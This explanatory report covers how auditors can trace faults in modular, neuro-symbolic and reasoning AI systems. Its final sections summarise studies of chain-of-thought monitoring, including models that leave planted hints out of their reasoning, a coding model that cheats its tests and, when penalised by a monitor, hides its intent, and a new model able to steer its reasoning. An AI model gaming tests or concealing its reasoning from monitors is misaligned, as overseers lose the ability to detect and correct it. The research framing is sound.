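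Even these weak results might help an auditor. In the hand-built system, which produced the longer logs, the model that read everything at once picked a step within five of the right one 43% of the time, which gives a human reader somewhere to start. All three methods also identified which of that system's agents caused the most failures, though they were often wrong about individual cases. The overall pattern could be enough for deciding which agent to repair first, but it would be a poor basis for blaming an agent's supplier for a particular loss.

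Part of the difficulty was that these logs recorded what each agent wrote but not what it had received, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. If an agent gives a wrong figure, for example, the reader can't tell whether it misread a document or was given the wrong one. The researchers judged that in at least 21% of the cases, developers could not reliably find the fault from such a log. They collected 220 new failures with full logs, including each agent's inputs and instructions, and provided an environment in which the judge could rerun the system from a chosen step.

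| Study | What the judge could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Nothing (random guessing) | 21% | 12% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Outputs, best method for each column | 54% | 14% |
| Chen and colleagues | Outputs | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues | Full log | 66% | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues | Full log and reruns | 67% | 33% |

The two studies used different failures, so the fairest comparison is within the last three rows. Full logs nearly doubled the share of decisive steps that the judge identified correctly, and reruns added a little more. But even with everything recorded, the judge missed the decisive step two times in three. It also had the correct answer to the task the agents had failed, which a real auditor may not have. Without that answer, the scores with a full log fell to 59% and 26%.

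Newer tools have improved on the original methods. Zhu (2026) reports in *StepFinder* that its method is better at finding the faulty step than language-model judges, and takes 79% less time than the fastest of them. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces how an error spreads from one agent to the next, and also improves on earlier results for finding the faulty step. But every method it tested was much worse at finding the faulty step than at finding the responsible agent.

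### When experts disagree about the cause

The scores above depend on each failure having one correct cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026) disputes this. Three experts independently labeled every step in 289 logs for the paper, and they disagreed about which steps had caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. For example, if an agent searches the web for a figure it could have calculated and finds the wrong one, one expert might blame the decision to search, while another might accept that decision and blame the choice of website.

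When In and colleagues ran language models several times on each log, the models found many of the causes the experts had named. The researchers conclude that earlier tests underestimated the models. This helps a developer, who can look at all the suggested steps and start with those every expert would fix. It helps less with accountability, because a supplier whose agent is one of three plausible causes can point to the other two.

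Who gets the blame can also depend on how a cause is defined. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through. Under the rule that Zhang and colleagues use, the first agent is responsible, because its error came first. Under the rule that Chen and colleagues use, the same log makes the checker responsible, because the system could still have recovered until the checker failed. At Tempe, Uber's software would be responsible under the first rule, and the operator, whose job was to catch the software's mistakes, would be responsible under the second. The NTSB's statement of probable cause resembles the result of the second rule, although the NTSB then asked why Uber had relied so heavily on one person.

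Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by planting the errors themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. To build it, researchers inserted an error at a known step in successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. The cause of each failure is therefore known, but a planted error in an otherwise successful run may be easier to trace than several small mistakes that together cause a failure.

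### Faults between modules

The search for the first faulty module can fail if every module works correctly. Suppose the invented bank has the right move-in date on file. Its first module reads the tenancy contract and outputs "5", meaning years. The second module treats the number as months, so it calculates the risk for someone who has lived at her address for five months, and the bank refuses the loan. Each module does what its own documentation describes. The auditor will find the fault only if she compares the two sets of documentation, or tests the modules together with a case whose answer she knows.

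Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed research on audits that look for such faults. From 4,259 documents, they found 58 that treated the integration of a system's parts as central to the audit. They distinguish three places where integration can fail:

- Between components of one system, as in the bank's mismatch of years and months.
- Between a system and the people or organisation using it, as when doctors misread a diagnostic tool's advice.
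- Between separate AI systems, as when a general language model summarises patient records for a second system that predicts risk.

The Tempe crash involved problems at the first two. The Volvo and Uber braking systems couldn't run together, and the software didn't warn the operator when it began to hold back the brakes. Davis and colleagues give the Boeing 737 MAX as a more serious example. Boeing changed the aircraft's control software without adequate review, and pilots had not been trained to counter its errors. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

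Aviation has had integration audits since the 1960s. They require independent auditors, a recognised standard and tests of the whole system for faults that no part can have on its own. Of the AI audits in the review, nearly three quarters were internal, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard. About two thirds of the documents proposed a method without applying it. Only 10% checked whether the connections between parts were compatible, which would have caught the bank's error.

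Limited access explains some of this. The parts of a system may belong to different companies, and an auditor who works for one often can't examine the others' modules. Only a quarter of the documents reviewed discussed involving outside vendors, and providers and users of general-purpose models rarely worked together to trace a risk through the whole system. The review is incomplete, because Davis and colleagues searched mainly academic databases and stopped in November 2024. Companies may also do more of this work than they publish.

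### Modules that do nothing

A module can also leave a convincing record without affecting the result. If the bank had a module called "fairness check" whose output no other module used, the log might show a passed check beside every refusal. An auditor who trusted the name would think the bank had tested its decisions for fairness.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, found many such modules in one publicly available agent system. It combines a language model with 25 modules named after ideas from cognitive science, such as "theory of mind" and "causal reasoning". This team, which is separate from the two that studied agents' logs, asked four questions about each module:

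1. What does it actually compute?
2. Is that a real algorithm, a table of fixed rules, a simpler method under a grander name, an unfinished stub, or only a name?
3. Does the result reach any output, by changing what the system does or returns?
4. What side effects does the module have?

Eighteen of the 25 modules computed a value that never reached any output of the working system. The other seven were at most partly connected to the output. Four of these added only decoration, such as a stock phrase. Two did real work that the system then discarded or replaced with a fake success message. One called the language model but left out seven results it had just computed. None of the 25 changed the system's course of action.

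The module names were misleading. The "global workspace" module is supposed to combine information from other modules and give a consciousness score, but it gave the same score, 0.3867, for all 200 different sets of content the auditors fed it. On the fourth question, the auditors found a different kind of fault. A memory module reset the random-number generator that the whole program shared, which changed the behaviour of two other modules. An investigator who looked only at the records of those two modules would have had trouble explaining the change.

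To check their reading of the code, the auditors chose 11 modules, wrote down what they expected to happen if they changed the inputs or wiring, and then ran the tests. No test contradicted what they had concluded from the code about whether a module affected the output. They also repaired two modules that contained real algorithms. After two rounds of repairs, one of these, a planning module, went from solving 3% of 36 test tasks to solving all of them. The audit could therefore distinguish useful modules that were badly connected from modules that contained no real algorithm.

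These results come almost entirely from one code repository, and nobody knows how common such modules are elsewhere. The auditors examined a second system but tested only one of its modules in depth. AI agents judged the code, and the team didn't measure whether different auditors would agree. For 14 of the 25 modules, the verdict rests only on the agents' reading of the code, although the line numbers are public for anyone to check. The team also wrote the planning tasks.

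The team estimates that an audit of this size, including some tests, takes an afternoon, which is short enough for the method to be used more widely. The auditor needs the source code, because someone with only queries or logs could easily miss that a module has no effect. The division into modules also helps, because each module's name is a specific claim that someone can test by changing the module's output and watching the final result.

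### Who answers for a module?

Modules can make it harder to hold anyone responsible, because each developer works on only one part. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers about guidelines that asked them to consider how their systems might cause harm. Many thought this was not their job. Engineers who made general components could leave the question of harm to whoever used those components in a product, while engineers further along the chain hadn't built the components and might not be able to change them. Each position is reasonable alone, but together they can mean that nobody considers how the finished system affects people.

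Widder and Nafus studied what engineers regard as their job, which may differ from what a court would hold their employers responsible for. They didn't compare these engineers with others who build undivided systems, so modularity may be only one of the reasons the engineers see their job as they do.

One could reply that modules make responsibility easier to assign if the companies define the interfaces in a contract. If the contract between the bank and its supplier specifies that the first module delivers time at address in months, the supplier is at fault for delivering years. If the contract doesn't specify units, the bank is at fault for joining the modules without checking. An undivided network has no such interface, so the two companies could not assign fault this way.

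Some laws already take this approach. Article 25 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply, though it exempts many free and open-source components. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further and makes one authorised company answerable for how a self-driving car behaves, whoever built its parts, so a victim or regulator doesn't have to find the faulty module first. The company can do that later, when it seeks compensation from its suppliers.

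Contracts are less useful for general-purpose models, because a supplier can't specify what a language model will do with every input. Davis and colleagues note that companies building on these models may be responsible for failures even though they have little control over the models. It is also unclear how much a company must modify a model before the company takes on its own legal duties under the AI Act.

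After the Tempe crash, the NTSB could attribute the loss of Volvo's emergency braking to a decision by Uber because the division of work between the two companies was clear enough. But in 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The car's operator was later charged with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

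## How much evidence does a symbolic layer on a neural network give?

In a hybrid system, such as the one in the invented loan case, a network produces named symbols and a readable part turns them into a decision. An auditor can check the readable part line by line, and in some systems a computer can prove it correct. To check whether the symbols mean what their names suggest, she has to test the network on cases with known answers, which gives her an error rate rather than a proof.

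### Three designs, step by step

In a concept bottleneck model, a network scores the input on each of a list of named concepts, such as "steady income". A second part, usually simple, computes the decision from those scores. Developers train the model on cases that people have labelled with both the concepts and the right decision.

A neuro-symbolic predictor also starts with a network that outputs concepts, but logical rules that the developers wrote in advance turn those concepts into a decision. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), developers often label only the decisions, because labelling every concept is expensive. The network then has to learn what each concept is from the labelled decisions and the rules.

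In the third design, a language model translates a written policy into formal rules, and each question or answer into formal statements. A solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of statements, then checks the answer against the rules.

| Design | What an auditor can verify | What remains opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | How the scores combine into a decision, if the second part is simple | How the network arrives at a score, and what else the score carries |
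| Neuro-symbolic rules | That the decision follows from the concepts and the rules | Whether the thing the network labels "pedestrian" is a pedestrian |
| Translation into logic | That the conclusion follows from the formulas | Whether the formulas mean the same as the original text |

The table applies only if the system uses the symbols to make its decision. Written rules can go unused, like the named modules that do nothing. Marconato and colleagues describe one common design that uses the rules only during training, to penalise outputs that break them. After training, the network predicts the decision directly and may break the rules.

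### Concept scores that carry more than their names

Suppose the invented bank's network scores "settled address" from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 means yes. It might give 0.97 to long-standing tenants in one neighbourhood and 0.91 to those in another, both correctly meaning yes. But the second part of the model could learn that applicants with 0.91 default more often, and refuse them. The auditor would see that these applicants have a settled address, but not that their neighbourhood counted against them.

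Researchers call this leakage. Training can encourage it, because developers often train both parts together to minimise

λ × concept error + decision error

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. With a small λ, the model loses little by distorting a concept score if this improves the decision. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, demonstrated this on an artificial task with two yes-or-no concepts, in which the right decision was "yes" if either concept was true. When λ was 0.01, the scores for the first concept looked more like the decision than like the concept. Training the parts separately does not necessarily help. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) recounts that researchers also found leakage in models whose concept part was complete before the decision part started training.

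The risk is greatest when the list of concepts omits something the decision depends on. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. The model may learn to encode signs of spread in the score for aggressiveness. If a doctor corrects that score, she also changes the hidden information, and the new recommendation may make no medical sense.

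Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Their main score compares how much information the predicted and true concepts each provide about the decision. In the artificial task, if each concept is true half the time, independently of the other, the true value of the first concept provides 0.31 bits about the decision. A predicted value that completely revealed the decision would provide 0.81 bits, so 0.5 bits would have leaked. A second score measures in the same way how much information the concepts provide about one another.

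A concept model can have a low leakage score because its decisions do not depend on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports the main leakage score for four types of concept model, each trained once. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and two more elaborate designs scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth scored only 0.002, because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts.

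The most thorough repair is to train the two parts separately and round every concept to yes or no before passing it to the second part. In the invented bank, 0.97 and 0.91 would both become "yes", and the difference between neighbourhoods would disappear. This usually lowers accuracy, especially if the concepts are incomplete. Less strict repairs leave some leakage. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a leakage penalty to training and reports that, together with its other changes, this reduced the main leakage score by 30%, from 0.208 to 0.145. The error in the concepts themselves fell by about half.

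High accuracy is no evidence that the concepts in a concept bottleneck mean anything. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a concept bottleneck can classify images correctly using random concepts if it has enough of them. The paper proposes splitting the decision into a tree of smaller decisions, each with its own few concepts, because a few random concepts are unlikely to be enough for any of them.

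*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that nobody has made clear in what sense leakage makes a model less interpretable when the list of concepts is incomplete. It adds that a partial explanation is still useful, and that experts' explanations are sometimes partial. This is a fair point for a developer who wants to understand a model's typical behaviour, but it is less reassuring for an auditor looking for discrimination, because the discrimination may be in the part the explanation leaves out.

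An auditor who can change the concept scores can run a more direct test by correcting wrong concepts in a sample of cases and checking whether the decisions improve. Parisini and colleagues regard this as the only robust indicator that a concept bottleneck is interpretable, and report that their leakage scores predict the result well.

### Right decisions from the wrong concepts

Even a network that outputs a plain yes or no for each concept can attach the wrong names to what it detects. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". The developers train the car's network on camera images labelled only "stop" or "go". The network could learn to swap the two concepts.

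| What is on the road | What the network reports | Decision under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go |
| A pedestrian | A red light | Stop |
| A red light | A pedestrian | Stop |
| Both | Both | Stop |

Every decision is correct, so the training procedure does not favor the right names. More data of the same kind would not help, because the table already covers every possible case. To get every decision right, the network must output "neither" when the road is clear, but in each of the other three situations it can output a pedestrian, a red light or both. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to get every decision right, only one of which uses the concepts correctly.

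Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. The decisions can be just as accurate as those of a network with the right concepts, but the explanations are false. If the invented bank refuses anyone without a steady income or a settled address, a network that swaps these concepts will refuse the right people and give many of them the wrong reason. An American lender that copied those reasons into its refusal letters would break Regulation B.

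Shortcuts become dangerous when someone reuses the concepts with a different rule. Suppose engineers put the driving network into an ambulance and add a rule that it may pass red lights in an emergency. The network reports pedestrians as red lights, so in an emergency the ambulance would drive on when there are people in the road. A formal proof would not reveal the problem. Engineers could prove that the car always stops when the network reports a pedestrian, but this would only show that it stops at red lights, because those are what the network reports as pedestrians.

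Nobody knows how often shortcuts occur in real products. Marconato and colleagues say the frequency is hard to gauge outside research, but they cite many studies in which ordinary training led to shortcuts on standard benchmarks. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports how well DeepProbLog, a well-known neuro-symbolic system, recognised concepts on two of these benchmarks. Its F1 score was 4% on a task with handwritten digits and 25% on a task with patterns of shapes. An F1 score is 100% only if the system finds every instance of a concept and raises no false alarms. Researchers use such tasks to study shortcuts, so other tasks may well produce fewer.

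The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. In the same experiments, one labelled example per concept raised the scores to 96% and 94%. The modified network compares new inputs with these examples, which should work best when the network represents different instances of a concept similarly. It may work less well for a pedestrian at night in the rain, who may not look much like the labelled example.

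Other remedies need no concept labels but don't remove every shortcut:

- Developers can train the network on a second task with a different rule. Emergency cases from the ambulance would expose the swap, because the right decision is then different for a pedestrian and a red light.
- They can make the network reconstruct the image from its concepts. This discourages it from using one name for both pedestrians and red lights, but it can't prevent a clean swap, which loses no information.
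- They can train several networks and look for disagreement. If equally accurate networks disagree about a concept, the developers know that the decisions alone don't settle what it means.

The risk of reasoning shortcuts depends partly on the rules, so an auditor can sometimes find it before anyone trains a network. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes a benchmark suite, RSBench, that includes formal procedures for checking whether a task allows shortcuts. However, *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) warns that one published method for analysing shortcuts can give "a confident, wrong, and unstable number" on benchmarks that mix different kinds of concept. Comparing the network's concepts with human labels is slower, but the results are easier to interpret.

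### From a written policy to logic

Banks and insurers already have their rules in writing, so a language model could translate these into logic and a solver could check a chatbot's answers against them. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service that does this, called Automated Reasoning checks. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it works with an invented policy on park fees:

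- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Seniors get 40% off, but every discount carries a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half the fee with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of credit and come in lots of five. Anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off.
- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether she can afford to visit in the low season. The chatbot says no, but she can if she uses credits. Without credits, she would pay $37.50 × 0.6 + $10 = $32.50, or $35.75 with tax, which is more than she has. With credits, the fee rises to $37.50 × 0.75 + $10 = $38.125, but she can cover $15 of it with credits that cost her $9 and pay the other $23.125 in cash. Her total is then $32.125, or $35.34 with tax.

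The solver found this counterexample. An and colleagues report that two language models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, wrongly accepted the chatbot's answer. An auditor can check the solver's result with a calculator, so it is much better evidence than a language model's assessment.

The result still depends on how the system translated "final expense". The formal version taxes what the visitor spends. If the park meant to tax the full fee of $38.125, the tax would be $3.81, her total would be $35.94, and the chatbot would have been right. Both versions are valid logic, so the solver can't settle which one the park meant, and someone has to ask the park.

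AWS lets customers review the translated rules in structured English and test them with examples. An and colleagues acknowledge that reviewing every rule can be hard when there are many complex ones.

### How often is the translation right?

Published accuracy figures for translating English into logic vary widely with the model and the text. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) tested three small language models on this task. On three standard benchmarks, between 66% and 74% of the translations matched the reference answers. On longer sentences designed to be difficult, only 23% of 3,000 translations did. Of the 3,000, 1,288 were malformed, so a program could reject them automatically. But about 1,000 were well-formed and wrong, and a solver would have accepted them as input. Larger models would probably do better.

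*NeuroSTAR* (2026) reports accuracies of 96.4% and 100% on two sets of requirements, after removing 48% of the benchmark data because the text was ambiguous or inconsistent. Real policies also contain ambiguous sentences, which nobody can remove before the audit. When the same system translated driving law, its main difficulty was that the formal vocabulary did not match the terms of the law.

The reference answers may also be wrong, in which case a translation that matches one repeats its error. *SemantEq* (2026) cites recent audits of mathematical benchmarks that found missing assumptions and statements that were true for trivial reasons.

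Even a high accuracy per sentence may not be enough, because a conclusion usually depends on several sentences. Suppose a loan decision rests on six statements, and the language model translates each correctly with probability 0.95. If the errors are independent, the chance that all six are right is

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

so about one decision in four rests on at least one wrong formula. To get all six right 95% of the time, the model would need an accuracy of about 99.1% per statement. At the 66% to 74% that Clark and Katz measured, the chance would be only 8% to 16%.

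Errors may not be independent, since a model that misreads "unless" once will probably misread it again. This can help, because when errors cluster in a few decisions, more of the other decisions have none. However the errors are distributed, the chance that all six are right is between 70% (if no two errors ever fall in the same decision) and 95% (if they always occur together).

A wrong formula can still lead to a correct answer, so auditors can't infer from a correct answer that the derivation behind it was sound. When Clark and Katz gave the unchecked translations to a reasoning program, the best model's translations for each benchmark led to correct answers on 87% to 99% of the questions the program could process.

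### Checking the translation itself

The solver's verdict may not reveal a bad translation. Suppose a policy requires an income above 30,000 euros, and the language model translates this as "below 30,000 euros". A solver that checks whether the rules are consistent will find that they are in both cases. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) examined 950 translations by language models that ran without error. In 260 of them, the solver gave the same verdict as for the reference version, although the two were not equivalent.

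A common safeguard is to translate the formula back into English and compare it with the original. Singh and colleagues found that this was barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.58 on a related set of 488 translations, where 0.50 is chance. A language model they trained to recognise faulty translations reached 0.96 on the 950. But this checker is itself an opaque network, so the auditor would be relying on one network to check another. *Position* (2026), which argues for symbolic checks, objects that any guarantee from a learned judge is only probabilistic.

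Clark and Katz's program, FOL-Proof, checks a language model's formula for a sentence without using a learned judge. It works out the sentence's possible meanings using a grammar of English that linguists wrote by hand, and a solver then tests whether the formula is equivalent to any of them. For example, "a manager approves every loan" could mean that one manager approves them all or that each loan gets some manager's approval. FOL-Proof accepts a formula for either reading and rejects formulas that match neither. If it can't analyse the sentence fully, it gives no verdict.

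FOL-Proof agreed with the reference answers at least 99.7% of the time on the language models' translations. When Clark and Katz allowed only certified formulas through, every answer the system gave was correct. But a single uncertified sentence blocked a question, so the system answered only 26%, 57% and 70% of the questions in the three benchmarks.

A machine can sometimes check whether a formula matches a sentence, at least in simple English, but it can't tell which meaning the writer intended. FOL-Proof certified some formulas that turned "some A is not B" into "no A is B", a reading its grammar allows but few people would choose. In a bank's policy, "some applicants are not eligible" could become a rule that no applicants are eligible. Clark and Katz also had to adapt the program to each benchmark's conventions, with a language model's help. Even a perfect translation of "she moved in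 last month" would be false if she moved in five years ago.

Other developers acknowledge this limit. *VeriTrans* (2026) describes an auditable translation system and expressly leaves open whether the formulas mean the same as the text. *CPUNeSy* (2026) proves that a system's conclusions are sound if it has read its sources correctly, and measures by experiment how often it has.

### A vendor's 99%

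AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claimed "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses and promised "provable assurance". AWS repeated the 99% figure in June 2026. A week later, its *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) added that the results depend on how well the customer defines the policy. No independent test of the service appears to be public.

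An and colleagues, who work for the company, tested the service on about 1,700 statements, roughly two thirds of which were valid. They report 99.4% "soundness", which they define as one minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals, so a checker that never approved anything would score 100%. The service approved only 179 statements, and 10 of those approvals were wrong. It failed to approve 962 valid statements, so its overall accuracy was 42.4%.

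| Checker | Soundness | Invalid statements approved | Valid statements approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS service, three translations must agree | 99.4% | 1.8% | 14.9% |
| AWS service, one translation | 98.4% | 4.8% | 28.0% |
| Three language-model judges must agree | 98.2% | 5.4% | 32.4% |
| One language-model judge with extended reasoning | 97.1% | 8.8% | 55.0% |

With one translation, the service performed about as well as three language models that judged the statements directly. Much of its low error rate came from requiring three translations to agree, which also made it approve far fewer valid statements. This caution may be worthwhile for a company that fears making wrong promises to customers. For an auditor, the service's advantage is that it supplies the formulas, the relevant rules and often a counterexample, which she can recheck with her own solver.

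According to AWS's documentation, the checks return findings but do not block an answer, so the company using the service has to act on the findings itself. An auditor therefore also needs a record of which findings the company ignored.

### What belongs in the audit file

An audit file for a hybrid system should let the auditor rerun the reasoning and test the symbols separately. It should also include evidence that the decision changes when the symbols do.

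| Part of the file | Contents |
|---|---|
| Concept labels | A definition of each concept, borderline examples, and the cases that people labelled |
| Concept tests | Error rates for each concept and each group of people, the pairs of concepts the network confuses, leakage scores, and the effect of correcting a concept |
| Rules | The version in force, with each rule linked to the clause it implements |
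| Translations | The original text beside each formula, other possible readings, and the cases in which the system gave no verdict |
| Proofs | Each derivation or counterexample, in a form the auditor can rerun |

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) suggests checking that every relevant requirement in the policy appears in the formal version, and that every formal rule has a requirement that justifies it. Its system numbers the requirements so that a reader can trace each rule to its source. It also compares the rules' decisions with those of a language-model judge, but the judge is the same model that translated the policy, so it may repeat a misreading from the translation. An auditor should use a different model as the judge or, better, a person who knows the policy.

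The concept tests will probably take the most work. To show with 95% confidence that a network gets a concept wrong less than 1% of the time, the auditor needs about 300 randomly chosen, labelled cases, and the network must get them all right. Testing 20 concepts for each of two groups of applicants therefore takes about 12,000 labels. A solver can recheck a typical proof in seconds, but people have to label the cases and redo some of that work whenever the developer retrains the network.

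## How much evidence does a model's chain of thought give?

An auditor has to test a network on labelled cases to learn what counts as a "settled address" in it, but she can read a chain of thought right away. In the invented loan case, she understands the paragraph that treats the applicant's recent move as a sign of instability. She still doesn't know whether the model would have refused anyone from that street and given a similar explanation.

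A model's chain of thought is better evidence if the model could not have reached its answer without writing it. Its value as evidence also depends on the purpose, because it can misstate why the model refused and still alert the auditor to something improper.

### Writing as working memory

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It produces each token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculations can build on one another before the next token appears. For a longer calculation, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back when it produces later tokens, as people do when they multiply two six-digit numbers on paper. If a task is hard enough, the answer depends on the written steps.

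In his talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025), the OpenAI researcher Korbak gives this as one reason why reading a model's reasoning can work as a check on the model. He adds that models struggle to keep information out of their reasoning, even when told to. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, recommends more research into the method but concedes that some misbehaviour will go undetected.

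Training also matters. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. Pachocki (2026) argues in *An Alien Mind* that if developers reward only the result and never grade the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it. Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, says the company has tried to follow this rule.

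The model has no direct incentive to report the real cause of a loan refusal, because it receives the same reward for refusing the right applicants whatever reasons it writes. A loan decision also requires less step-by-step work than multiplying six-digit numbers, so a model could probably settle on a refusal in one pass through its layers, before writing anything. The law may therefore require reasons for the kind of routine decision in which the model least needs its written reasoning.

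### Planted hints

To test whether a chain of thought is faithful, researchers plant a cause and see whether the model's reasoning mentions it:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks it is B.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, since the hint very probably caused the switch.
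4. They check whether the chain of thought in those cases acknowledges the hint.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, used this design with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the relevant cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. For hints that resembled misconduct, such as an answer obtained without authorisation, the figures were 20% and 29%.

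Both models acknowledged hints less often on harder questions. This doesn't contradict the argument about working memory, because copying a hint is easy even when the question is hard.

The team also trained models in settings where following a wrong hint earned the reward. The models learned to follow the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in their chain of thought in fewer than 2% of cases.

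At rates like these, a chain of thought that doesn't mention a factor is very weak evidence that the model didn't use it. Suppose a model relies on an improper factor in 20% of its decisions, and its chain of thought mentions the factor in a quarter of those decisions and in no others. If an auditor reads a chain of thought that doesn't mention the factor, she should lower her estimate of the probability that the model relied on it from 20% to only about 16% (0.15 ÷ 0.95). If the chain of thought does mention the factor, she should raise her estimate to 100%.

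METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, replied later that year in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, which repeated the experiment with more complicated hints. When a model had to write out the working to use a hint, the working almost always appeared in its reasoning. The two results are compatible, because a chain of thought often omits a simple influence, such as a professor's opinion or an applicant's street, but is much less likely to omit a plan that takes many steps.

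### An unfaithful account can still expose misconduct

An auditor who only wants to detect misconduct doesn't need a faithful account, because one revealing sentence may be enough. Suppose the loan model writes that many people on the applicant's street default, then adds three reasons that had no influence on the refusal. The bank couldn't use those three reasons in a refusal letter, but the sentence about the street still gives the auditor evidence that the model used the applicant's address.

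In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used a weaker model to monitor a coding model for cheating, such as making the tests of its code pass without solving the problem. The monitor caught about 95% of the cheating when it could read the coding model's chain of thought, compared with about 60% when it saw only the model's actions.

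Baker and colleagues used such a monitor in training, penalising the model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. A little of this training improved the model's behaviour, but with too much, the model kept cheating and stopped writing about it. A developer who does this loses the evidence of cheating without stopping it, and may not notice, because an honest model's reasoning would also contain no suspicious sentences.

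### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), published in December of that year, turned this kind of detection into a standard measurement. One model performs a task, and a monitor answers a question about what it did. The researchers then compare the monitor's answer with what they know to be true. They use three kinds of test:

| Kind of test | Question for the monitor | Example |
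|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Did a change that the researchers made influence the answer? | A planted hint |
| Process | Which steps did the model take? | A maths problem that only certain theorems can solve |
| Outcome property | Does the result have a particular property? | Code that cheats its tests |

The score, called g-mean², is

share of real cases the monitor catches × share of innocent cases it clears

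A monitor that catches 90% of misconduct cases and clears 80% of innocent ones scores 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). One that flags everything scores 0 because it clears none of the innocent cases, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25. The score gives both rates equal weight, although misconduct is usually rare. In 54,000 harmless tasks, a monitor that clears 99% would still raise 540 false alarms.

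OpenAI found that most of the models it tested were fairly monitorable, though not perfectly. Monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final answers. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, perhaps because the model had more chances to write something revealing.

This last finding leads to what OpenAI calls the monitorability tax. A developer can often get answers of the same quality from a large model that reasons briefly or a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model is easier to monitor, but its longer reasoning takes more computing power in total, and this extra computing is the tax. Baker and colleagues had earlier used the same phrase for the improvement in behaviour that a developer gives up by not training on the chain of thought.

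In either sense, the developer bears the tax, and much of the benefit goes to others, such as people whom an undetected fault would harm. A company whose rivals don't bear it has a commercial reason to stop doing so.

### Can a model control its own reasoning?

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought is less reliable if the model can control what it writes there. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (Yueh-Han et al., March 2026) tested whether 13 models could do this. Each of the more than 13,000 tasks combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain relevant words or write only in lowercase. The instructions were harmless, but a model that can't avoid a word when asked probably can't keep a plan out of its chain of thought either.

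Even the best model scored only about 15%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the instruction 2.7% of the time in its reasoning, but 61.9% of the time when a similar instruction applied to its final answer. Larger models had more control, but control fell with longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning.

This was good news for auditors because it suggested that models had little control over their written reasoning. Six months later, OpenAI released a model that could follow such instructions most of the time.

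### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The accompanying safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), compares the model with its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran some of the tests.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about its reasoning, in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
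| Followed such instructions in AISI's own test | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it solved half the time without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

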